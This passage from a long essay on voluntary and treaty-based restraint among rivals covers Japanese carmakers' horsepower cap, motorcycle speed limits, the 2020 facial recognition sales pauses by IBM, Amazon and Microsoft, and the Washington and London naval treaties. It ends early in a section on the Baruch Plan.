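Japanese car makers restrained themselves without quotas or fines, a practice they call *jishu-kisei*, or mutual self-restraint. It began in the mid-1970s, when the police and government grew worried about *bosozoku*, street gangs who sped on motorcycles and in cars. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association suggested that its members mark speedometers no higher than 180 km/h and fit a device that cut off the fuel at that speed, according to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008).

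Around 1989 the car makers added a limit on power. More than 10,000 people a year were dying on Japan's roads, the highest legal speed was about 100 km/h, and the companies were bringing out a new generation of sports cars. To head off stricter regulation, they agreed that no car for the home market would have more than 280 metric horsepower (about 276 in British and American units). The agreement was not legally binding (Car Throttle, *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained*).

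The 280-horsepower cap may have come from Nissan's Fairlady Z, then the most powerful Japanese car. The source for this is weak, an anonymous 2004 post on the Club Lexus forum called *gentlemans agreement removed*, but the choice would have been sensible because a cap at the leader's current level did not force any company to weaken a car it already sold, and it let the others catch up.

Car makers soon found that they could exceed the limit while reporting figures within it. Nissan rated its Skyline GT-R at 280 horsepower, but the car produced about 320, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*. Rivals could have bought one and measured its power on a dynamometer. They had little reason to object, because Nissan could not advertise the extra power without openly breaking the agreement. The official figure also gave the government no sign of a power race.

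A bulb maker that cheated on the Phoebus agreement could profit at the other members' expense, so the members used fines to deter cheating. Car makers were deterred by fear of regulation instead. A company that boasted of 350 horsepower might have provoked a law that bound every car maker, including itself. This fear discouraged open breaches even without a penalty, but it did little to discourage secret ones. The Phoebus laboratory, by contrast, could catch a firm even if nobody outside the cartel cared how long its bulbs lasted.

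The makers also kept competing in other ways. Car Throttle's *60s American Muscle And 90s JDM Legends Have More In Common Than You Think* describes how they improved four-wheel drive, rear-wheel steering and systems that helped a car turn. It raises the question of whether these would have appeared if the firms had been free to compete on power. Nobody can know, but the limit probably moved some engineering effort from engines to handling.

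By the late 1990s road deaths were falling as cars gained airbags and better brakes, and foreign manufacturers were selling more powerful cars. According to the Club Lexus post, the limit was meant to last only three years, but the companies kept it when the economy weakened because a power race would have been expensive. If so, they had come to value the limit for saving them money as well as for preventing a law.

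In July 2004 the association's chairman, Itaru Koeda, ended the limit, saying the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. Honda began selling a 300-horsepower Legend that autumn. Restraint on speed lasted longer, and in 2008 The Japan Times still called Japan the world leader in "automotive moderation".

### German cars and fast motorcycles

German carmakers wanted to avoid a general speed limit on the autobahn, much of which has none. In the 1980s the Green party and environmental groups, alarmed by dying forests, campaigned for one. BMW and Mercedes-Benz began to fit their most powerful cars with electronic limiters set at 250 km/h, and Audi did the same. BMW's twelve-cylinder 7 Series of 1987 was one of the first cars to have one. The companies published no agreement, so it is hard to tell how much they negotiated and how much they copied one another.

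The carmakers that agreed to the limiter gave up little, since few drivers wanted to go faster than 250 km/h, whereas a general speed limit would have made every fast German car less attractive. Porsche did not take part and went on selling faster cars, apparently without being punished. The other makers later weakened the limit by charging customers for a higher one, in some cases above 300 km/h. Germany did not adopt a general speed limit, but opposition from drivers may explain that better than the limiters do.

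Motorcycle makers agreed to limit top speeds only after competing openly to raise them. Honda's Super Blackbird of 1996 could reach nearly 290 km/h. Suzuki's Hayabusa passed 300 km/h in 1999, with a speedometer marked up to 350, and Kawasaki was preparing the ZX-12R to beat it. Some in Europe talked of restricting or banning such motorcycles. Around 2000 the main manufacturers informally agreed on a maximum of 300 km/h, and Suzuki gave the Hayabusa a speed limiter and a speedometer with a lower top marking.

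Motorcycle magazines verified compliance for free, since they tested the top speed of every important new model. But they could not stop a firm that wanted the publicity of going faster. In 2007 the small Italian maker MV Agusta launched the F4 R 312, named after its claimed top speed of 312 km/h. Kawasaki later got around the limit with the Ninja H2R, a motorcycle for racetracks only. In 2016 a rider took one to about 400 km/h on a closed bridge in Turkey.

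## Companies that paused facial recognition without an agreement

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each restricted their facial recognition business within four days of one another. There is no sign that they had agreed to do so, whereas the car and motorcycle makers had at least an informal understanding with their rivals. Each of the three was free to change its mind, and many other firms kept selling the technology.

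### How software matches a face

Facial recognition software finds a face in a photograph and turns it into a list of numbers, called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates. The software scores how similar two templates are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold, which the user can set. A phone compares the face in front of it with one stored template, its owner's. Police usually compare a suspect's photograph with a database, such as mugshots, and get a list of possible matches.

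Searching a large database produces many errors even when the error rate is small. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs produces about ten false matches. Requiring a closer match would remove some of them, but the software would also miss more of the people the police are looking for.

Google had doubts about the technology long before 2020. In May 2011 its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said Google was "unlikely" to launch a general database of faces, partly because the law was uncertain in Europe, according to The Register (2011). Later that month he told a conference that Google had built such technology and "withheld it". He told another audience that the system could identify the people in a room. It had a 50% chance of recognising someone facing the camera if the internet held at least 13 pictures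 of them, the Star Tribune reported.

Google kept working on other uses of the technology and soon bought a facial recognition company. In *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog gave this as a reason to distrust Schmidt's promise. But Google never released the face search, and Schmidt correctly predicted that "some company is going to cross that line". Clearview AI, founded in 2017, copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites without permission and sold police a tool to search them.

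In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A year later Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that Amazon's program, Rekognition, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching faces.

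In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested matching by using Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. It got 28 false matches, including one for the civil rights leader John Lewis. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which Amazon said was too low for police work. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 matching algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate showed little difference. At ten times the error rate in the earlier example, a search of a million photographs would produce about 100 false matches.

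More accurate facial recognition can reduce the risk that police arrest the wrong person, but it also makes it easier to track everyone. After the 2018 study, Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5%, but this did not reassure people who feared surveillance.

### Four days in June

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM (2020) wrote to five members of Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It opposed anyone's use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national discussion about whether the police should use it at all. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020), IBM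 would also end research and development. According to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, however, it would keep supporting existing clients.

On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. The company wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped this would give Congress time to make rules. It exempted organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children, including Thorn, Marinus Analytics and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon did not explain why it was acting then. The ACLU had been campaigning for such a step for two years.

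In 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". Microsoft had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Smith praised IBM and Amazon but warned that if every responsible company left the market, only companies "not prepared to make a stand" would remain.

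| Firm | What it stopped | Duration | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition to anyone | No end date | Specialised systems; support for existing clients |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition | One year, then indefinite from May 2021 | Groups fighting trafficking; federal agencies not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Until a suitable federal law | Police abroad; federal agencies not mentioned |

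These firms gave up much less by holding back alone than a rival does in the prisoner's dilemma. Microsoft had no police sales to lose, and Amazon earned little from its few known ones. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's first police customers, paid about $7 a month for searches. Continuing to sell to the police during the protests might have harmed the companies more than pausing did, by damaging their reputations and losing them the goodwill of their staff.

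Acting separately also let the companies avoid most antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A firm may lawfully copy a rival's announced decision. American courts call this conscious parallelism and require further evidence before inferring a conspiracy, such as private talks or a decision that would make no sense unless the others had promised to join in. Each company had its own reason to act, and their differing terms suggest that they had not negotiated common ones.

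A joint promise not to sell to police would have been much riskier than pausing separately, because a court might have treated it as an illegal boycott. After the *Professional Engineers* ruling, the companies could hardly have defended it by arguing that the software was dangerous. But without an agreement, they had no way to inspect each other's sales or punish a company that resumed them.

### Who supplied the police

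Most police forces that used facial recognition had never bought it from these three companies. Clearview had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada, and the Japanese firm NEC had 20, according to *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Idemia, a French firm, worked with the New York police. Clearview's figure includes some free trials, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*, so it overstates the number of paying customers.

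Clearview, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling facial recognition to the police. The Next Web (2020) reported that Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, used his larger competitors' departure to advertise his company's belief in "responsibly used facial recognition".

Federal agencies also kept using facial recognition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). Between October 2019 and March 2022, they used four outside services and at first required no training in facial recognition. Six of the agencies reported about 63,000 searches, or 69 a day, which was an undercount, according to Techdirt's *Oversight Report Finds Several Federal Agencies Are Still Using Clearview’s Facial Recognition* (2023). All but one of the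 seven used Clearview, according to Criminal Legal News' *Government Accountability Office Issues Report*. The GAO found that three had stopped using such services by April 2023.

Clearview already had most of its customers before the pauses, so it would be wrong to conclude that the pauses gave it the police market. More than 2,200 organisations had received its software by February 2020, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition*. Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* reports that police at Nashville's airport started using it in May 2020, a month before the pauses.

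The pauses may also have helped Clearview by sparing it competition from much richer companies. Amazon already supplied computing services to many public bodies and could have added cheap face searches. Its absence may have kept the technology out of some small police departments, but there is no way to know how many would have bought it. By 2023, according to Ton-That, Clearview had run nearly a million searches for American police.

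The pauses also did not address the harm that specialist suppliers' software was already causing. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software from DataWorks Plus produced a false match. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

### Exceptions and reversals

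Amazon exempted groups fighting trafficking from its moratorium, so police could still benefit from Rekognition when investigating trafficking. The FBI was using both Thorn and Marinus Analytics during the period the GAO studied. Amazon had named both as Rekognition users, so the FBI probably kept some access to the software through them.

In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project to find weapons, explosives and nudity in images with Amazon's Rekognition software. Amazon replied that its moratorium covered only police comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that the project did not break it. This may well be true, but outsiders could not check how the FBI used the software.

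In 2023, journalists reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government. The system would let police and immigration officers search photographs as well as fingerprints. IBM argued that it was neither "general purpose" software, the phrase used in IBM's letter, nor mass surveillance. The contract did not break the wording of the letter, but IBM was again helping police to match faces.

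Microsoft's promise applied only to police departments. Soon after Smith made it, the ACLU published emails from 2017 and 2018 showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. Microsoft later added the ban on police use to its terms of service, and in 2024 it extended the ban to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud.

Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, rejected facial recognition a year before the others did (*Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*, Government Technology). In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people.

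### Did the pauses change the law?

Amazon and Microsoft both tied their pauses to action by Congress, and The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) suggested that the pauses might speed up that action. A bill that Democrats introduced on the day of IBM's letter would have banned police from using facial recognition on body-camera footage without a warrant. The House passed it in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate did not. Five years after the pauses, Congress had passed no general law on police use of facial recognition.

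Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU of Washington, 2021). The extension may have been meant to give Congress more time to regulate facial recognition, but Congress did not do so.

Cities and states did more than the companies, but they had started earlier. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and California barred it from police body cameras. In March 2020, Washington State passed a law, sponsored by a state senator who also worked for Microsoft, that allowed police use with some safeguards. The ACLU objected that such laws would make police use legitimate, and its lawyer Matt Cagle urged Microsoft to stop promoting them (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

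Boston banned city use of facial recognition later in June 2020, and that September Portland, Oregon, banned both city use and use in many private businesses. Vermont and Maine strictly limited police use. But California let its ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the end of 2022, and Virginia and New Orleans loosened their bans that year.

The companies' example may have made these laws easier to pass, since legislators could point out that even the sellers had doubts. But the same protests and campaigns pushed both the companies and the legislators to act, so the order of events doesn't show how much the pauses contributed. The case that the pauses affected norms is weak, though stronger than the case that they affected the supply of software.

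Laws and lawsuits restricted companies that had refused to pause. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face templates without consent. After people sued under it, Clearview promised in 2020 to stop dealing with private companies, and a 2022 settlement with the ACLU made much of that promise binding nationwide. Clearview left Canada in July 2020 while regulators were investigating it. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet.

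Clearview has continued to fight such measures. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was still contesting a British fine from 2022, and argued that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview also still does business with the American government. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also wants to give its own facial recognition tool to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

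### Meta stops and starts again

Facebook turned off the system that recognised people in users' photographs in November 2021 and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people. Its parent company, Meta, paid about $2 billion in all to settle lawsuits in Illinois and Texas over the system. Meta considered adding facial recognition to its first Ray-Ban smart glasses in 2021, but decided against it for technical and ethical reasons.

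The glasses then became a success, with more than 7 million sold in 2025, and Meta returned to the idea. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes a planned feature called Name Tag that would tell wearers who they were looking at. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted it partly to distinguish the glasses from future competitors, such as devices from OpenAI. An internal memo suggested launching during a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to object would be busy with other matters. The feature Meta gave up in 2021 had been causing it legal trouble, but the company now saw facial recognition as an advantage in a new race.

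In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found parts of Name Tag in the app that works with the glasses. The code had been there since January, though Meta said it had not made a final decision. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), Meta removed the code a day after the report but denied that the report was the reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited public outcry in *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), and the timing supports that view. Outsiders could find the code because anyone can download the app, but they cannot inspect a police department's searches or a company's private prototypes.

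In July, after the removal, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still considering the feature (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said that blind people's most common request was to know who was in the room, and that they wanted to recognise people they knew, not search a database of everyone. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) described Meta's patent on a system that recognises people at a social event and edits clips of them into a highlight reel.

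## Naval limits before and after the First World War

In February 1922 the five largest naval powers signed a treaty that fixed how many battleships each could keep, and they destroyed dozens of ships to comply. Unlike the companies that paused facial recognition, which made no promises to one another, these states agreed to exact limits on tonnage and gun size. Britain and Germany had tried to reach a similar agreement before the First World War but failed.

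### How HMS Dreadnought reopened the race

With its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany sought a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's in capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted a real chance of winning a defensive battle in the North Sea. He reasoned that Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

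Britain had a long lead in battleships, but it made that lead much less valuable in 1906 by completing HMS *Dreadnought*. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It could keep its distance from an older battleship and still outgun it. Later ships of this kind were called dreadnoughts, and navies soon compared their strength by counting only those. By that count, Germany was only one ship behind Britain in 1906, though it had far fewer of the older battleships.

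Britain would have lost its lead even if it had not built HMS Dreadnought, because the United States and Japan were already designing similar ships. Building first gave Britain a small head start. Germany added dreadnoughts to its programme in 1906, and in 1908 it raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four.

In 1909 British ministers suspected Germany of secretly ordering guns and armour early to build ships faster than its published plan. The suspicion was largely mistaken, but Britain responded by ordering eight dreadnoughts in a year. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, then proposed that the two governments exchange information about their shipbuilding. According to Woodward's history of the rivalry, they discussed this through 1910 and 1911 without reaching an agreement.

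### Fewer ships or a promise of neutrality

Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships so it could stay ahead at lower cost. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a war on the European continent. According to Sass in *World War I Centennial*, the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin from 8 to 12 February 1912 with a proposal to limit both fleets.

Germany was about to pass a law adding three battleships to its programme, and it offered to delay them but not to give them up. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, first asked Britain for absolute neutrality and later for neutrality only in wars that Germany had not started. Britain still refused a firm pledge, as *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War* recounts, and would state only that it would not make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

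Britain feared that if it stayed neutral, Germany would defeat France and dominate the continent, and a slightly smaller German fleet would not have made up for that. A deal exchanging British neutrality for German naval limits was also hard to guarantee, because Britain would have had to honour its promise in a single crisis, perhaps years away, while Germany could start building again at any time.

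In March 1912, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday" and start no capital ships in 1913. Germany planned to start three that year and Britain five. Churchill presented this as a good deal for Germany, which could remove five British ships by giving up three of its own. But the holiday would also have preserved Britain's lead and left German shipyards without orders. Germany rejected the proposal in 1912 and again in 1913.

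According to 1914-1918-online, the Anglo-German naval talks never had a chance, since neither government would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any concession. Lack of money limited Germany's fleet more than diplomacy did. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58% of Britain's total, which was below Tirpitz's target of two-thirds.

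### Hughes's opening offer

Germany lost its fleet at the end of the war, but Britain, the United States and Japan then began a naval arms race. An American programme of 1916 included 16 capital ships, 15 of them still unfinished in autumn 1921. Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, which were faster than battleships but usually had thinner armour.

Britain tried unilateral restraint at the end of the war, cancelling three large ships in the hope that the United States would slow down too (Goldstein and Maurer 1994, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*). The United States kept building, and by 1921 Britain was preparing to build four new ships.

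On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan build no capital ships for ten years. The delegates had expected a speech of welcome. Hughes also named the ships that each country should give up. Under his plan, the United States would scrap all 15 of its unfinished ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and 15 old ones. Britain would abandon its four new ships and scrap 19 old ones, some of which it had already broken up. Japan would give up seven new ships, ten old ones and eight that it had not begun.

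The plan covered nearly 1.9 million tons of ships, according to figures in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). It would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10 (The Spectator, 1921).

Hughes based the quotas on the strength each navy already had. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985), he expected demands to keep rising if each power argued from its own needs.

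### The terms of the Washington Treaty

The treaty of 6 February 1922 also included France and Italy.

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The tonnages come from the treaty's text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States. Many accounts give France and Italy a ratio of 1.75, which fits the 500,000 tons Hughes first proposed for the two largest navies but not the final 525,000.

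No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or have guns larger than 16 inches. The powers could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old, and with a few exceptions they could not start replacements until November 1931. France and Italy could start some ships from 1927. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes wanted it to scrap. In return, the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two, as Naval Gazing (2018) explains.

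The treaty also set rules for scrapping ships. Each power had six months after the treaty came into force to make the ships it had to give up at once unfit for combat, including by removing their guns and ammunition. It had 18 months to sink them or break them up, though it could keep one as a target. The powers had to tell one another when they began a new capital ship or carrier and how large it was, but none had the right to inspect another's ships.

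Britain, Japan and the United States also agreed not to strengthen their bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands. The freeze covered the Philippines and Guam for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa (now Taiwan) and several smaller island groups for Japan. It did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands. The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any power could end it for all five by giving two years' notice.

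### What the ratio meant in Japanese waters

According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would have to be at least 50% stronger than theirs. They therefore wanted 70% of American tonnage, or 367,500 tons against 525,000, which would have made the American fleet only 43% stronger. The treaty gave Japan 60%, or 315,000 tons, which made the American fleet 67% stronger. By the planners' rule Japan needed 350,000 tons to be safe, so the treaty left it short by 35,000 tons, or one battleship of the largest permitted size.

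This assumes that the whole American fleet would arrive. The United States needed 472,500 tons, or 90% of its total, to be 50% stronger than Japan. If more than a tenth of its fleet stayed in the Atlantic, was under repair or was lost on the way, Japan would be safe even with 60% of the American tonnage.

The freeze on fortifications made such losses more likely. With no fully equipped American base beyond Hawaii, a damaged ship would have to travel thousands of miles to a major dockyard. John Maurer concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific (in Goldstein and Maurer).

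### Why agreement was possible in 1922

All three main powers wanted to save money. Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister, had admitted to parliament in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States. Britain owed large war debts, and since 1919 its government had told the armed forces to plan their budgets as if no great war would come for ten years, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022). American leaders doubted that Congress would pay to finish the 1916 ships.

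The United States was still in the strongest position because it had the most money and the most ships under construction. President Warren Harding said privately that America would race if the others refused to agree. But if all three powers had completed their programmes, American, British and Japanese tonnage in 1928 would have stood at about 10 to 11 to 9, according to an estimate in Goldstein and Maurer. By agreeing to stop building, the United States got a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 instead.

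Kato made a similar calculation for Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that he saw limits would also reduce the American fleet and make it less of a threat. On 1 December he warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a race might leave Japan with less than 60% of American strength. His chief naval expert, Kato Kanji, opposed the ratio and tried to go behind the minister's back to the naval staff in Tokyo, but the minister overruled him.

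Capital ships were also hard to hide. Each took years to build and needed one of the few yards large enough, so rivals would usually have time to respond before an illegal ship joined the fleet.

Hughes also secured a political settlement, which Haldane had failed to do. Britain let its alliance with Japan lapse, and a looser treaty that also included the United States and France replaced it. Another treaty promised equal access to trade with China. Britain was willing to give up the alliance because it valued good relations with the United States more. In 1912 it had refused Germany's request for neutrality because it thought this might upset the balance of power in Europe.

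### The Japanese telegrams

Hughes had help from the Black Chamber, a secret American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley. It deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the U.S. Army. In one telegram, dated 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to seek 70% of American strength and then, if necessary, 65%. If that failed, they could accept 60%, provided that Japan kept the *Mutsu* and the powers limited their Pacific fortifications. They were to avoid accepting 60% without those conditions if they could.

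The final agreement closely matched the third position, but it's hard to say how much the telegrams contributed. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes them as having "mixed importance" because some translations arrived late, but concludes that they helped bring Japan to its minimum. Markle argues that they mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided. Hughes had announced his ratio two weeks before Tokyo sent the telegram, and the American ambassador in Japan was reporting that its government would compromise. The telegrams probably made it easier for Hughes to wait.

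### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships too. He proposed limiting Britain and the United States to 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers and Japan to 270,000 tons, with separate quotas for submarines. France resented its small share of capital ships and refused any limit on total tonnage for the other types. Britain wanted more cruisers to protect its trade, but did not have to object because France had refused.

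The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Few existing cruisers were as large as the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but navies now built up to it because a smaller ship might have to fight a stronger one. Britain and Japan began large cruiser programmes, and the other powers followed.

Aircraft carriers also benefited. The United States turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two capital ships. Hughes's proposal had set no limit on naval aircraft, because a navy could easily adapt commercial aircraft. The political scientist Hedley Bull later warned that limits on long-range nuclear missiles might divert competition in the same way.

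President Calvin Coolidge tried to extend the ratio to cruisers at a conference in Geneva in 1927. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range cruisers. Britain had many bases and long trade routes, and said it needed 50 to 70 cruisers, many of them smaller. A navy with 400,000 tons could have 40 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 57 of 7,000 tons, so equal tonnage did not guarantee equal strength. The British total was also far more than the United States would accept at a conference meant to reduce spending. Naval experts dominated the talks, which failed. In 1929 Congress authorised 15 cruisers.

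The governments made more progress in London in 1930. They agreed to start no replacement capital ships until the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped nine more capital ships between them. These three also limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan was allowed about 60% of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines.

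France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships, so the treaty included an escalator clause. If shipbuilding by a country outside the limits threatened Britain, Japan or the United States, the threatened power could exceed its quota and the other two could increase theirs in proportion. Without this clause, Britain would have risked falling behind France or Italy by keeping its promise to Japan and the United States.

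Japanese politicians who supported the 1930 London treaty suffered for it. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted it against the wishes of the naval staff, and a nationalist shot him later that year.

### False weights and an open exit

The treaties measured a ship by its standard displacement, its weight when ready for sea but without fuel. Outsiders could not easily check this figure. An extra 1,000 tons lowers a large cruiser in the water by only about 40 centimetres, and a full load of fuel lowers it more than that.

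Several navies understated the tonnage of their ships. Japan reported its *Mogami* class of cruisers at 8,500 tons, though it had designed them for about 9,500. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British dockyard staff found that it was well over the 10,000-ton treaty limit. The United States reported the *Lexington* at 33,000 tons by leaving out some 3,000 tons of protection, under a treaty clause meant for rebuilding older ships.

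American code-breakers broke Japan's 1930 naval code and learned that the rebuilt battleship *Nagato* could reach 26 knots, which Japan had not disclosed. The US Navy gave its next battleships a speed of 27 knots, according to Markle.

The treaties ended because Japan openly withdrew, not because of cheating, which produced some overweight cruisers but did little to change the balance between whole fleets. After Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, its leaders were less willing to cooperate with Britain and the United States, and its navy demanded equality with theirs. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington and London limits expired at the end of 1936.

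Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in London that year that limited the size of ships but not the size of fleets. It capped capital ships at 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any Washington power failed to join, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan did not join, so the 16-inch limit applied.

In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Japan hid the ship behind screens, and the United States did not learn the ship's true size until after the Second World War. Foreign navies could tell that Japan was building battleships, but not how powerful they were.

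### What the treaties achieved

The case for the Washington Treaty rests on the warships that were never built. Maurer argues in Goldstein and Maurer that the treaty prevented a cold war at sea between Britain and the United States, and that the later race in cruisers was much cheaper than one in battleships would have been. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), drawing on the naval historian John Jordan, argues that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five powers fairly well, and that the Second World War does not make it a failure.

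The treaty saved the United States money, but less than it might seem. American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s, according to Thomas Buckley's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer. The treaty saved the cost of finishing and running 13 more capital ships, but some of that money probably went to carriers and naval aviation, and the country still had to buy new battleships in the late 1930s.

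Other writers doubt that the limits restrained anyone who wanted to build. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the agreement "but a truce", and Costlow notes that it followed the way politics in London, Washington and Tokyo was already moving. The arms control analyst Bruce Berkowitz went further, suggesting that tight budgets would have stopped the battleships without a treaty.

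Berkowitz's claim fits poorly with what happened before the conference. Britain had already cut its naval construction unilaterally and had twice sought an agreement with the United States in 1919, but American construction continued. By the winter of 1920–21 the British government had reluctantly decided to compete. All three governments wanted to spend less, but none would stop while the others kept building, and the treaty removed that obstacle.

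Naval limits could not restrain a power that had come to prefer a race, as Japan had by 1934. Maurer thinks Britain and the United States then made a serious strategic mistake by trying to preserve the limits instead of taking Japan's departure as a signal to rearm.

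## Nuclear arms control from the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the materials and plants needed to make them. Only the United States had the bomb then, whereas the powers that met in Washington in 1921 had all had battleships to trade. The Soviet Union was already trying to build its own bomb, and it refused the offer. The two countries agreed on their first important limit in 1963, on tests that each could detect without sending inspectors to the other.

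### What Baruch proposed

The Baruch Plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In March 1946 they proposed an authority that would own every dangerous part of the atomic industry worldwide, including all uranium mines and plants for processing and enriching uranium (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented a version of the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June. The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Countries could run research reactors and make radioactive tracers under licence.

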